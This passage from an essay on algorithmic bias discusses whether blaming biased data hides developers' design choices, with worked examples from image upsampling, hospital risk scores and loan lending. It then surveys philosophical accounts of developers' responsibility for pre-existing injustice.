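The most accurate rule never shows a cat. The middle rule, which corresponds to posterior sampling, turns as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats, so it shows cats as often as they really occur. A cat is still four times as likely as a dog to come out wrong, because the same number of errors falls on fewer cats. Showing each animal half the time equalises the error rates but produces far too many cats. Jalal and colleagues prove that if one group is a majority and the blur can confuse it with others, no method can both equalise the groups' error rates and keep the groups in their true proportions.

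The developer therefore has to choose between kinds of fairness, and between fairness and accuracy, whatever the data. LeCun's own remedy, equalising the categories during training, involves such a choice. Alex Rubinsteyn, another participant in the Twitter debate, pointed out that this is an algorithmic decision.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried the same comparison on human faces. They trained PULSE and four other methods twice, once on about 87,000 faces spread roughly evenly over seven racial categories, and once on about 20,000 of those faces, more than 80 per cent of them labelled white. They then used a classifier to check whether each sharpened face belonged to the same category as the original. The results for three of the methods were:

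| Method | Wrong category after mostly white data | Wrong category after balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| DDRM (a diffusion model) | 68% | 36% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |

Balancing the data nearly halves DDRM's errors, so to someone using DDRM, the data look like the problem. But switching from DDRM to posterior sampling would have reduced errors slightly more, even with only the mostly white data. The balanced collection was also more than four times as large, so its size may explain some of the improvement.

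All five methods became fairer with balanced data, but none of them passed a statistical test of fairness. PULSE's results were the strangest. When given blurred images that contained no information about race, it produced almost nothing but white faces after training on mostly white data. After training on balanced data, it produced no white faces, and nearly all its output fell into the categories "Southeast Asian" and "Latino Hispanic". Changing the data did change whose faces appeared, as LeCun had said it would, but it did not make PULSE's output balanced.

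Sara Hooker, in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that a model's design can cause or worsen bias. One design choice she discusses is how long to train. Networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early may reduce accuracy mainly for people with few examples in the data. Another choice is whether to use differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any one person's record. These techniques usually add noise, which hardly affects a pattern shared by a million people but may erase one shared by fifty. Stinson mentions that such methods can blur data about people with disabilities until it no longer represents them.

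Neither choice would do as much harm to a group with plenty of examples, so the data still contribute to the harm, but Hooker's argument shows that developers can't count on fixing them. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her two conditions for a "data fix" to work: developers must know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm, and they need complete and reliable labels for those attributes. Developers rarely have both. Even if they do, a program may use a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race.

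### Harm from accurate data

A design can also do harm when the data are accurate. The Toronto school boards had an accurate list of names, but they filled online classes alphabetically, which left pupils with Z surnames, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waiting for teachers. Stinson calculates from US census data that surnames beginning with X, Y or Z are about nine times as common among Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders (6.8 per cent) as among white Americans (0.75 per cent).

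Stinson once supervised an exam for about 80 students at the end of the alphabet, all but one of them Asian. Sorting them by name did no harm because their hall had the same desks, light and paper as the others. In Toronto, a lottery would have left as many pupils waiting for a teacher, but it would not have selected them by a proxy for ethnicity. Hiring enough teachers on time would have left nobody waiting, so the sorting rule was not the only cause. Ferrara (2026) similarly argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that inequality in networks is not simply a product of biased data. For example, a route planner designed to improve traffic flow may ruin shops in one neighbourhood by sending all the pedestrians elsewhere.

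The Toronto case shows that biased data is not the only source of biased results. LeCun said he didn't think it was, and one case isn't enough to show how often the rule matters more than the data. A study of American hospitals is more useful because the program was widely used and its manufacturer changed it.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial program that hospitals use to find patients who need extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, programs of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for extra care. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses,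 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

The program's developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, which seems a reasonable measure of need because sicker people usually cost more. But black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent less on them for the same illnesses. In the study's sample, black patients cost 12 per cent more than white patients on average ($8,442 against $7,540) but had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20). Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the disparity would raise the black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

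The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in records of more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic illnesses. This removed more than 80 per cent of the bias on one measure.

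The cost records may have been accurate, but they reflected unequal access to care. We could call the data biased in that sense, since without that inequality the program would have treated the two groups more alike. Collecting more records would have made the program better at predicting cost but no better at finding the sickest patients. Choosing a different label helped, and the manufacturer could do that without waiting for American health care to become more equal. The new label may have some of the same problem, because patients who rarely see a doctor can have undiagnosed illnesses.

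The original developers were not necessarily careless. Obermeyer and colleagues say that this kind of bias can arise from reasonable choices, but developers can still explain those choices and, if necessary, change them.

### Does blaming the data hide these choices?

"The data were biased" can mean that the world supplied biased data, or that the developer trained a program on biased data. Only the second meaning mentions the developer, and it naturally leads us to ask why the developer used that data.

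Some developers do seem to reason from the first meaning. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* is an interview study of experts in the field. Some participants, mainly developers and entrepreneurs, agreed that bias was a problem but concluded that they had no obligation to correct it because it was unintentional. One developer admitted to using biased datasets and explained, "we're using the data we can get". Other developers in the study thought that somebody had to act. Interviews like these can't show how common the excuse is. The excuse is also weak, because people can be negligent without intending harm, and someone who knows that a dataset is biased can't plead ignorance.

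LeCun drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He blamed the data and then told engineers what to do about them. PULSE's creators also blamed the data, but they added a discussion of the bias to their paper, along with a model card, a short document describing what a model is for and where it fails. Calling a flaw external therefore does not necessarily hide the choices involved. It depends on what else the speaker discloses. LeCun disclosed very little in his short first tweet, which may be why so many people objected to it.

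People can also hide choices by making the opposite claim, that the data are objective. In *Too old, too foreign, too replaceable?*, a study of ageing immigrants at work, a compliance officer in finance said that AI "gave the old bias a new, modern-looking reason". Managers could now question the officer's work and make it sound like analysis instead of prejudice. The study found this pattern among only six participants and treats it as provisional. A company could use both claims, first selling its program as objective and then blaming the data after somebody proves that the program discriminates.

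### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call the worst version of this "agency laundering". Their main illustration is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair has the authority to do it but doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it, so the chair appoints a committee of people who are certain to vote for abolition. When the colleagues complain, the chair says the committee decided.

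On their definition, someone launders their agency when five conditions hold:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. They give another person, process or thing a causal role in it.
3. They suggest that this person, process or thing has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, they obscure their own causal role.
5. As a result, they fail to give an adequate account of events for which they are responsible.

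The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Another chair might also expect a committee to abolish the subject, but appoint it out of a sincere belief that departments should govern themselves democratically. This chair owes the colleagues an explanation for setting up the committee, and can truthfully cite that belief.

The hospital program's developers would have admitted a mistake without laundering their agency if they had said, "We used cost because we had good records of it, and we didn't check whether it worked equally well for black patients." People can also launder their agency without making a mistake. Abolishing the subject may have been sensible, for example, but the chair still prevented colleagues from asking for the real reasons.

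Rubel and colleagues apply their definition to several organisations, including Facebook. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target a category called "Jew hater", which came from what users had written in their profiles, and that its software suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true, but they still call her statement laundering because it directed attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to sell advertisements with very little human checking. This seems a bit harsh, since Facebook also promised to address the problem, although they reply that the promise shows the problem was within its control.

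Their example from Uber is closer to the dispute over exogenous factors. Uber raises fares when passengers outnumber drivers, and it alerts drivers through its app when it expects such a shortage. If enough drivers respond, the shortage ends and fares return to normal, so some drivers get an ordinary fare they wouldn't have gone out for. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said of such pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber designed the pricing system and sent the alert that helped to end the shortage, so he was describing as exogenous a price that his company partly determined.

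Houston's school district combined laundering with a questionable measure. It dismissed teachers based partly on software that tracked their pupils' test scores, and defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Even if it was, pupils' progress is not the same as their teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association had noted that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such scores. The district therefore told the dismissed teachers they were ineffective without really having measured their effectiveness.

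By contrast, Rubel and colleagues think the Wisconsin Supreme Court avoided laundering in a case about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider the score but required them to support their sentences with independent reasons, so a judge can't simply point to the program.

Stinson describes a more familiar way of shifting blame. In December 2020, the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations at Stanford's hospital left out junior doctors who worked directly with infected patients but included senior staff who saw no patients. The hospital's trustees blamed "the algorithm". Like using the computer as a scapegoat, blaming the algorithm obscures the role of the people who chose the rule.

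Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder their agency inadvertently. If so, the developer who used "the data we can get" might be laundering their agency in good faith. Asking the developer for a fuller explanation would then be better than accusing them of deception.

### Do people blame the builders less?

In the last step of their argument, the critics predict how an audience will react, and experiments on blame give some indirect evidence about this. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, cite earlier research suggesting that people react less strongly to a biased decision when an algorithm makes it than when a human does. If that is right, an organisation could avoid some criticism by handing the decision to a program. But they also mention an opposite reaction, in which people vandalised autonomous vehicles after a self-driving car killed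 a pedestrian.

Across three studies, 1,153 participants judged how much to blame an AI system, its developers and its users for a harmful decision. Simple explanations of the decision made no difference to blame. But when the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for example because it cited race or gender, participants blamed developers and users more, but not the machine. Blame for developers depended mostly on how unfair the decision seemed, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Blame for the machine depended mainly on whether participants thought blaming machines made sense.

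These results are somewhat reassuring because participants blamed developers and users heavily, and those who also blamed the machine did not blame it alone. People seem willing to hold developers responsible when the discrimination is obvious, but in most real cases it isn't. Researchers found the hospital program's bias only because they obtained its scores along with the patients' medical records.

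The studies also don't test the excuse itself, because participants didn't compare a company that blamed its data with one that admitted a design error. A direct test would give everyone the same case, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified women, but vary the explanation. One group would read that the program learned from biased records, another that its programmers chose a poor measure of ability, and a third that the programmers chose to use records they knew were biased. If the first group blamed the company much less than the third, that would support the critics, because those two explanations can describe the same events.

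Blaming the data drew more scrutiny to builders in at least one case, the Twitter dispute over PULSE. LeCun's tweet led other researchers into a long public discussion of loss functions, search methods and the failure to test PULSE. But they were experts, and a rejected job applicant who hears "the data were biased" may not know what to ask next.

### Why it can still be right to blame the data

Biased data are often the main cause of a program's bias. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment on 400 engineers, biased data accounted for most of the bias in the predictions. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, PULSE got people's race right between 79 and 90 per cent of the time after its creators retrained it on more diverse faces. That is much better than the balanced version in Laszkiewicz and colleagues' study, though the two figures come from different tests. In such cases,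 a critic who refused to name the data as a cause would give bad advice to anyone trying to fix the program.

However, the advice has to address the right flaw. "Get better data" helps if the program has seen too few dark-skinned faces, but not if it predicts cost when it should predict illness, unless "better data" includes a better label. It can also be unclear what counts as better data, because that depends on the purpose. The Verge gives the example of a set of faces that accurately reflects the British population. It would be mostly white, so a program trained on it would probably still work best on white faces.

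Critics also risk overcorrecting. If they trace every biased result to the developer, they may overlook deployers and governments. The manufacturer of the hospital program chose the label, but each hospital decided how many patients to enrol and what to do with the scores. Neither the manufacturer nor the hospitals could give black Americans equal access to doctors. Likewise, a better sorting rule in Toronto would have spread the delay more fairly, but only the school boards could have hired the teachers sooner.

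Some of PULSE's critics made a similar point. The researcher Vidushi Marda wrote that she was asking for a fundamental rethinking of the institutions that design and deploy this technology, not for more diverse datasets. She, too, wanted people to look beyond the engineers, but toward institutions, which can answer questions and change their policies. If a company says only that society is biased, no particular person or institution has to respond.

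## Must a developer answer for injustice that existed before the system?

A company that blames society for a disparity in its algorithm's decisions is sometimes right about the cause. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) describes such a case, called Bank Loan. A bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, and members of an ethnic minority, group B, get fewer loans than members of the majority. The disparity disappears when comparing people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of B do worse on these measures because they face discrimination in education, housing and work, so they really are less likely to repay.

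If the bank and the developer hide nothing, the complaint that blaming the data shifts accountability does not apply. If they also had no part in the discrimination, the injustice is exogenous in both senses: the repayment model takes it as given, and neither company could have prevented it. Even then, philosophers disagree about whether the bank may use the scores as though their history made no difference. Most of them write about the lender or employer that makes the decision. A separate developer may owe less because it doesn't decide who gets the money, but it does choose what the program predicts and which facts it uses.

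### Is accurate prediction enough?

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and an accurate program gives each of them a high or a low score. In both groups, 90 per cent of high scorers and 50 per cent of low scorers would repay. The bank lends only to high scorers.

| | Majority | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, who get loans | 800 | 400 |
| Low scorers, who don't | 200 | 600 |
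| Low scorers who would have repaid | 100 | 300 |
| All applicants who would repay | 820 | 660 |
| Share of good borrowers the bank turns away | 12% | 45% |

The scores are calibrated, which means that a given score implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. Yet the bank turns away 45 per cent of the good borrowers in B and only 12 per cent of those in the majority. This is because a larger share of B has low scores, and half of all low scorers are good borrowers whom the program can't distinguish from the rest. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, points out that any algorithm designed to maximize accuracy will make more of these pessimistic mistakes about a disadvantaged group.

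Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, recounts a dispute over the same pattern in the COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had received a "high risk" label about twice as often as white ones. The program's defenders replied that, at each score, about the same percentage of black and white defendants reoffended. Some people conclude that such calibration is all that fairness between groups requires. Lippert-Rasmussen disputes this in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, arguing that in ordinary hiring we don't take a lack of calibration to show unfair bias.

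Someone who thinks accuracy is enough in Bank Loan needs three premises: that the bank's proper business is lending to people who will repay, that it treats applicants fairly if it treats equal risks equally, and that it has no duty to make up for wrongs other people committed. The first premise has support beyond profit, because half the low scorers would default, and a default can cost a family its home. The second is more contentious, because it assumes that the reason someone is a risk makes no moral difference.

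### Compounding an earlier injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) thinks the reason does matter. She distinguishes two ways injustice can enter data. "Accuracy-affecting" injustice makes the data false, as when sexist managers underrate women who do their jobs well. "Nonaccuracy-affecting" injustice leaves the data true but regrettable, as when a poorly funded school leaves its pupils with fewer skills. Better record-keeping should reduce the first kind but won't affect the second, which is the kind in Bank Loan.

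According to Hellman's principle, an actor has a reason not to do something that will compound an earlier injustice, though other reasons can outweigh this one. An actor compounds an injustice if it takes the injustice, or the injustice's immediate effects, as its reason for acting and thereby extends or entrenches the harm.

In one of Hellman's cases, a life insurer charges Amy more because her partner has abused her and abused women are more likely to die. The higher price is actuarially correct, but the insurer has used the abuse as a reason to make her even worse off. In another case, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school never taught her. The employer is judging her skills, not her schooling, but Hellman thinks it still bears some responsibility, though less than the state, because it chooses its criteria and their weights in a society where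 schooling is unjust.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because her income is low, and her income is low because of discrimination at work. The discrimination then also keeps her from buying a house. Changing the inputs may not help. Hellman imagines a lender that knows its reliance on income disadvantages black applicants, and so switches to credit history, health and marital status. The same discrimination may have affected these too.

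This duty is narrower than a duty to compensate victims or to build fairer institutions, both of which Hellman treats separately. The bank only has to give some weight to the fact that a refusal would extend the harm. It is hard to say how much weight, and in some cases the principle seems to count against both lending and refusing. If the bank lends to a low scorer from B and she defaults, the discrimination may harm her more than it would have if the bank had refused.

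### One applicant's history or a whole group's prospects?

Eidelson agrees that accurate selection can be objectionable but gives a different explanation. He argues that when resources and opportunities differ by race or gender, the pattern itself does damage. Employers who find that race correlates with skill start using race as a proxy for skill. People who expect to be turned away then have less reason to acquire skills, which preserves the correlation. Disadvantaged people often live near and depend on one another, so one person's bad luck also hurts others. If the group is stigmatized, other people are less inclined to help. Even an omniscient employer who always chose the people who would do the job best would reproduce the pattern.

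The two views differ in a case where two applicants have the same low score. One is a member of B who arrived from abroad last year and has never suffered an injustice that explains his small savings. The other is a woman from the majority whose former husband threatened her into signing for his debts. Hellman's principle gives the bank a reason to be lenient with her but not with him. On Eidelson's view, the bank has a reason to hesitate before refusing him, because the refusal adds to a racial pattern. Her case would matter on this view only if it were also part of a pattern, such as one between men and women.

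Eidelson considers his own objection more plausible as moral theory, and a better explanation of ambitious laws against discrimination. Hellman has replied that harmful patterns matter but don't fully explain our unease about algorithmic prediction. The case of the woman with the debts gives Hellman some support, since the woman seems to have a complaint that doesn't depend on how many others are in her position. Eidelson's view is easier for a bank to apply, because it can check its lending figures without investigating anyone's personal history. But on his view, the refused applicant can say only that the bank is making society worse, not that it has wronged her in particular.

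### A shared duty without blame

The philosopher Iris Marion Young doubted that we should look for a wrongdoer in cases like this. *AI and Structural Injustice*, by Himmelreich and Lim, retells her best-known example. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her flat because a property developer has bought the building. She can't afford anything near her job, so she settles on a flat 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have, and she and her children face homelessness. Everyone she dealt with may have been decent and law-abiding.

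Young used the term "liability model" for the usual way of assigning responsibility, in which we look back for someone to blame. For structural injustice she added a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions help to reproduce an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame, and people can meet it only by acting together. Young meant the second model to supplement the first, so a loan officer who discriminates is still to blame.

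Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, apply the model to AI. They think nearly everyone involved shares responsibility, including executives, engineers, governments and the ordinary people who use these services. Kasirzadeh also draws on Young, and uses a story to show how little a fair algorithm may achieve. A technology company moves into a city and drives up housing costs. Mandy, a low-paid single mother, loses her home. Under public pressure, the company offers cheap loans through an algorithm that meets a recognised standard of fairness. Mandy gets the largest loan available but still can't afford the rents, and will probably fall into debt. The story works better as a criticism of the fairness standard than as an illustration of blameless responsibility, because the company helped to cause the housing shortage, while the bank in Bank Loan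 did nothing comparable.

When nearly everyone shares a duty, it may also be unclear what each of them should do. Young suggested four considerations for deciding this: power to change the structure, privilege gained from it, an interest in changing it, and the ability to act through a group. The bank has the power to change its own lending rules and could help change other banks' rules through its trade association. A vendor that sells scores to 200 banks has power over the scores but none over wages. Members of B have the strongest interest in change and know most about the problem, though it seems harsh to expect people the bank turns down to do much of the work.

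Lin and Chen give more concrete advice for each stage of building a medical system. They say developers should start by looking at who gets neglected. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects black people and is about as severe. Developers didn't create that gap, but they can decide which disease to work on.

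Developers can also avoid reproducing an existing injustice by choosing a different label, as a study by Pierson and colleagues shows. Poorer patients and patients of colour report more knee pain than doctors' severity gradings of their X-rays would predict. A program trained to copy those gradings would have reproduced this mismatch. Pierson's team instead trained a program on a diverse set of X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, and its predictions explained much more of the difference between groups than the doctors' gradings did. The X-rays contained signs of this pain that the doctors' guidelines, developed decades earlier mostly from white British patients, did not cover.

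Critics, including the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, have objected to Young's claim that this responsibility involves no blame. It is hard to see how the responsibility could stay free of blame forever. If the bank knew for ten years what its lending did to group B, could cheaply have offered better terms, and never discussed it, we could reasonably blame it for the neglect, though still not for the original discrimination.

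### Are two equal risks alike?

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's argument in *Proceed with Caution* (2021) is in one way more radical, because they deny that the bank in Bank Loan follows a fair procedure by treating like cases alike. Most people who object to Bank Loan accept that the procedure is fair in this way and object to the outcome instead.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine an accurate mortgage program and several applicants with the same credit risk. One is a single mother whose career has gaps because she couldn't find affordable childcare. Two others, a couple, live in a district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway, where lenders once refused loans because of residents' race (a practice called redlining). Another applicant has faced fewer such disadvantages, or none. The program treats them all alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that in an unjust society this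 means treating unlike cases alike, because injustice explains some people's risk and not others'.

Leaving race out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because even a neighbourhood's average temperature can be a proxy for race. Redlined districts tend to be hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees. Leaving race out also makes it harder for the bank to find out how far race affects its decisions.

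They conclude that people who rely on such programs must take special care. They use the term "doxastic negligence" for forming a belief about how to treat someone from a program's output alone. A loan officer should ask whether there are options besides yes and no, such as a different interest rate, and whether a refusal would hurt this applicant more than another. An officer who can't tell how far injustice has affected an applicant should give her the benefit of the doubt while finding out more.

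Whether two applicants are alike depends on why we are comparing them. The single mother and the more fortunate applicant are alike if we want to know who will repay, but they may not be if we want to know who has a claim to leniency. A bank that says it is only asking who will repay has not misjudged how alike they are, so a critic has to show that it should also be asking something else. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that we need a view about justice to decide which similarities count, and that readers could endorse the duty of care without calling it procedural. Their argument therefore depends more on disputed views about just outcomes than it first appears to.

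They also consider the worry that so much caution would paralyse lenders, and reply that injustice on a massive scale is worse than slow decisions and that the bank can keep lending as long as it stays ready to revise its rules. This answers the worry about delay better than the worry about defaults. If the officer gives a low scorer the benefit of the doubt and approves the standard loan, the borrower has an even chance of defaulting. Changing the loan's terms looks more promising.

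### When a better test widens the gap

Muralidharan and his co-authors reject the assumption, which they find in most accounts of algorithmic bias, that adding to an unjust inequality is always wrong. Their counterexample is Taylor Swift, who benefits from several kinds of prejudice because she is white, heterosexual and conventionally good-looking. Every ticket she sells widens the resulting inequalities. Perhaps the state should tax her and redistribute the money, but it is hard to believe she does wrong by selling tickets. Likewise, an unprejudiced homeowner does no wrong by selling before prices in the neighbourhood fall, even if many such sales together produce segregation.

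These cases count against the view that every causal contribution to injustice is wrong. They don't refute Hellman, because the bank, unlike Swift, takes people's disadvantage as a reason to treat them worse.

The main example in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* concerns diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Trained graders examining images of patients' eyes detect 90 per cent of the cases that need a specialist. A new program detects 97 per cent among members of an ethnic group M and 100 per cent among everyone else. Members of M are already worse off. They make up at least 20 per cent of diabetics but only 7.3 per cent of referrals, because fewer of them attend screening. With the program, their share of referrals falls to 7.1 per cent.

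To see how this can happen while more of them get help, suppose 100,000 people who need a specialist attend screening, 7,300 of them from M. The table also includes a variant of the program that detects only 89 per cent of cases in M and a clinic that uses the program for everyone except members of M.

| Who examines the images | Cases found in M | Cases found in others | M's share of referrals |
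|---|---|---|---|
| Graders for everyone | 6,570 | 83,430 | 7.3% |
| Program (97% and 100%) | 7,081 | 92,700 | 7.1% |
| Variant (89% and 100%) | 6,497 | 92,700 | 6.5% |
| Graders for M, program for others | 6,570 | 92,700 | 6.6% |

The program finds 511 more cases in M than the graders do, and M's share falls only because the program finds 9,270 more among everyone else. If the clinic rejected the program to protect M's share, 511 people in M would miss a referral and nobody in M would gain anything.

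The variant, by contrast, finds 73 fewer cases in M than the graders, so a doctor who used it on members of M would give them worse care than they could already get. Muralidharan and his co-authors argue that every reasonable moral view would condemn this, because doctors owe each patient at least the accepted standard of care. The clinic could avoid the problem by keeping graders for M. M would then make up 6.6 per cent of referrals, a lower share than with the original program, but nobody would be worse off than before. M's share of referrals is therefore a poor guide to whether the clinic has wronged anyone, and it is more useful to ask how each group would have fared without the program.

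Even so, the developer of the better program may have more to do. The program still misses 219 cases in M and none in anyone else. People who value equality for its own sake, or who give priority to the worst off, will see a reason to close that gap. On other views, 97 per cent may be the most that anyone is entitled to. The cost of closing the gap also matters. If it came from a shortage of images from M, and the developer could cheaply collect more, the developer would need a good reason not to.

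### When may critics call a program biased?

Muralidharan and his co-authors conclude from cases like this that critics may use a campaign, guideline or law to call an algorithm biased only if nobody could reasonably reject the accusation. Such an accusation demands that someone do something about the bias. Making that demand of people who could reasonably disagree is authoritarian, they argue, because it subjects those people to the critics' will and not to moral truth.

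They set a high bar for reasonable disagreement. It has to persist when both sides reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and care enough about morality. They think disagreement about teaching evolution, for instance, fails this test. But several theories of justice pass, and when reasonable theories conflict, the least demanding one wins. They conclude that an algorithm counts as biased against a group, for public purposes, only if three conditions hold:

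1. It is less accurate for that group than for others.
2. Using it violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of distributive justice.
3. Nobody could reasonably deny that the violation involves the algorithm's users shirking their responsibilities.

If the bank's program is equally accurate for both groups, the first condition rules out calling it biased before we compare theories of justice. That settles very little, because the bank's critics can call the lending unjust instead. They would still be making a public demand, and we would have to ask whether anyone could reasonably reject that demand.

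The answer depends on which theories are reasonable. Muralidharan and his co-authors suggest a libertarian or classical liberal standard, but they exclude libertarians who think racial discrimination by private companies is not wrong at all. Those libertarians would have to show that such discrimination neither disrespects nor harms anyone, or that the disrespect and harm don't matter, and Muralidharan and his co-authors doubt that they can. This is a good but ordinary moral argument, and egalitarians could try the same kind of argument against libertarians in general. Muralidharan and his co-authors accept that their standard would become more demanding if the egalitarians succeeded. Critics and companies would therefore still have to argue about justice before they could agree on which accusations are permissible.

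The requirement to give reasons that everyone could accept also falls only on the campaigner. Yet the bank has power over its applicants, and other philosophers have asked the powerful to justify themselves. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, uses the same democratic ideal to argue that decision-makers must justify their systems' outputs to the people affected. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI that helps to shape society's basic institutions must itself meet a standard of public justification. Refusing a loan may not be a moral demand, as the bank might reply, but it affects the applicant's life at least as much as a campaigner's accusation affects the bank, so it would be strange to require such reasons only from the campaigner. Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural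 Bias*, doubts that public reason is the answer on either side, and would rather audit the unstated moral assumptions of the societies that build and use algorithms.

The requirement also might not pass its own test. According to the paper, it plausibly applies to academic papers that offer ethical frameworks for legislators to adopt. Careful people disagree about whether campaigners must meet so strict a standard, so a guideline that imposed it on them might be open to reasonable rejection.

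Even if the argument succeeds, it limits what critics may publicly demand and does not show that the developer did nothing wrong. Muralidharan and his co-authors accept that a program can be objectionably biased even when nobody is entitled to accuse it of bias publicly. They also say that a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use imposes nothing on anyone. A developer deciding what to release therefore can't use their argument as an excuse and has to ask which view of justice is correct, not only which views are reasonable.

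### Who should repair society?

The third condition depends on whose job it is to correct the background injustice. In the eye-disease example, members of M face discrimination from employers, so many do insecure gig work and can't afford time off for screening. Past injustice has also left them with less education and less medical knowledge. The paper argues that a diagnostic tool is the wrong means of solving these problems, and that one can reasonably deny that solving them is the job of clinicians, or even the hospital system, rather than a government ministry or a charity.

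A perfectly accurate program would find only 219 more cases in M than the current one does. But if members of M came to screening as often as everyone else, and made up just a fifth of those who need a specialist, about 23,200 members who need one would attend instead of 7,300. Even the ordinary graders would then find nearly 20,900 cases. Low attendance therefore leads to far more missed cases in M than the program's errors do, and the developer can't send people to the clinic.

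Besides a ministry, the clinic and the developer could help. The clinic chooses its opening hours, and evening sessions might suit people who lose a day's pay when they come in the morning. The developer might be able to make the program work with a portable camera, which nurses could take to places where gig workers gather. Neither change would end discrimination at work, but both could reduce its effect on people's eyesight.

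Dividing the labour makes sense only if somebody does each part. If the ministry does nothing for years, the clinic can't go on citing the ministry's responsibility as though someone were dealing with the problem. Young's model has an advantage here because it bases each party's responsibility on what that party can do given what the others are actually doing. But we can ask only so much of each party. A small developer that had to correct every injustice affecting its users might never finish a product, and M would lose the 511 extra referrals.

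### Changing what follows from a prediction

The bank, too, can do more than move its cut-off score. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) models this choice for mortgage lending. Under some conditions, existing differences in financial stability persist at any cut-off unless the lender adopts a policy that leaves some people needlessly worse off. The best intervention depends on how hard it is to change conditions outside the lending decision and how much the policymaker values equality compared with efficiency.

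We can see why a new cut-off might fail by adding some more invented numbers to Bank Loan. Suppose repaying a loan improves a borrower's finances by 1 unit and defaulting worsens them by 2. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is $p$, the expected gain is

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than two thirds. High scorers, with a 90 per cent chance, gain 0.7 on average. Low scorers, with a 50 per cent chance, lose 0.5. Averaged over all 1,000 applicants in each group, including those who get no loan, the results are:

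| Policy | Majority | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to high scorers only | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Also lend to low scorers in B | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| Lend to everyone, with help that raises low scorers' chance of repaying to 80% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

Under the original policy, B falls further behind even though the program is accurate, because fewer of its members get a loan that would help them. Lending to B's low scorers on the same terms makes things worse, since half of them default. Helping low scorers repay, for instance with smaller instalments or advice when they struggle, benefits both groups and narrows the gap. B still gains less than the majority, so even this policy would not undo the earlier discrimination.

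The answer depends on the numbers. If borrowers lost only half a unit when they defaulted, perhaps because the law protected their homes, low scorers would gain 0.25 on average from an ordinary loan, and a lower cut-off would help B. Changing the prediction also works better when the prediction is wrong. If biased records hid the fact that low scorers in B already had an 80 per cent chance of repaying, correcting their scores would benefit them as much as the help does, without the expense.

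In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2018) makes a similar proposal for criminal justice. She argues that officials who can assess risk reliably should respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could send reminders or arrange transport instead of keeping him in jail. An accurate prediction would then direct help to people whom injustice has put at risk.

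Someone has to pay for the help. The bank might recover part of the cost from loans that would otherwise have failed, and could fairly ask the state for the rest if the state had tolerated the discrimination. The developer doesn't decide what the bank offers, but it could build the program to estimate how each applicant would manage with smaller instalments or a payment holiday, as well as with the standard loan. It would need records of such loans, which it could get only from a lender that had already tried them.

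## Are users' choices and future data outside the system?

A bank learns how people repay only from the loans it makes, so its data depends partly on its own earlier decisions. The developer of its lending program may have had no influence over the initial records, but after a year of use, many of the newest records exist only because of what the program recommended. A platform can similarly influence users' choices, which companies often describe as outside their systems, because people can only click on what it shows them.

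### Two districts with equal crime

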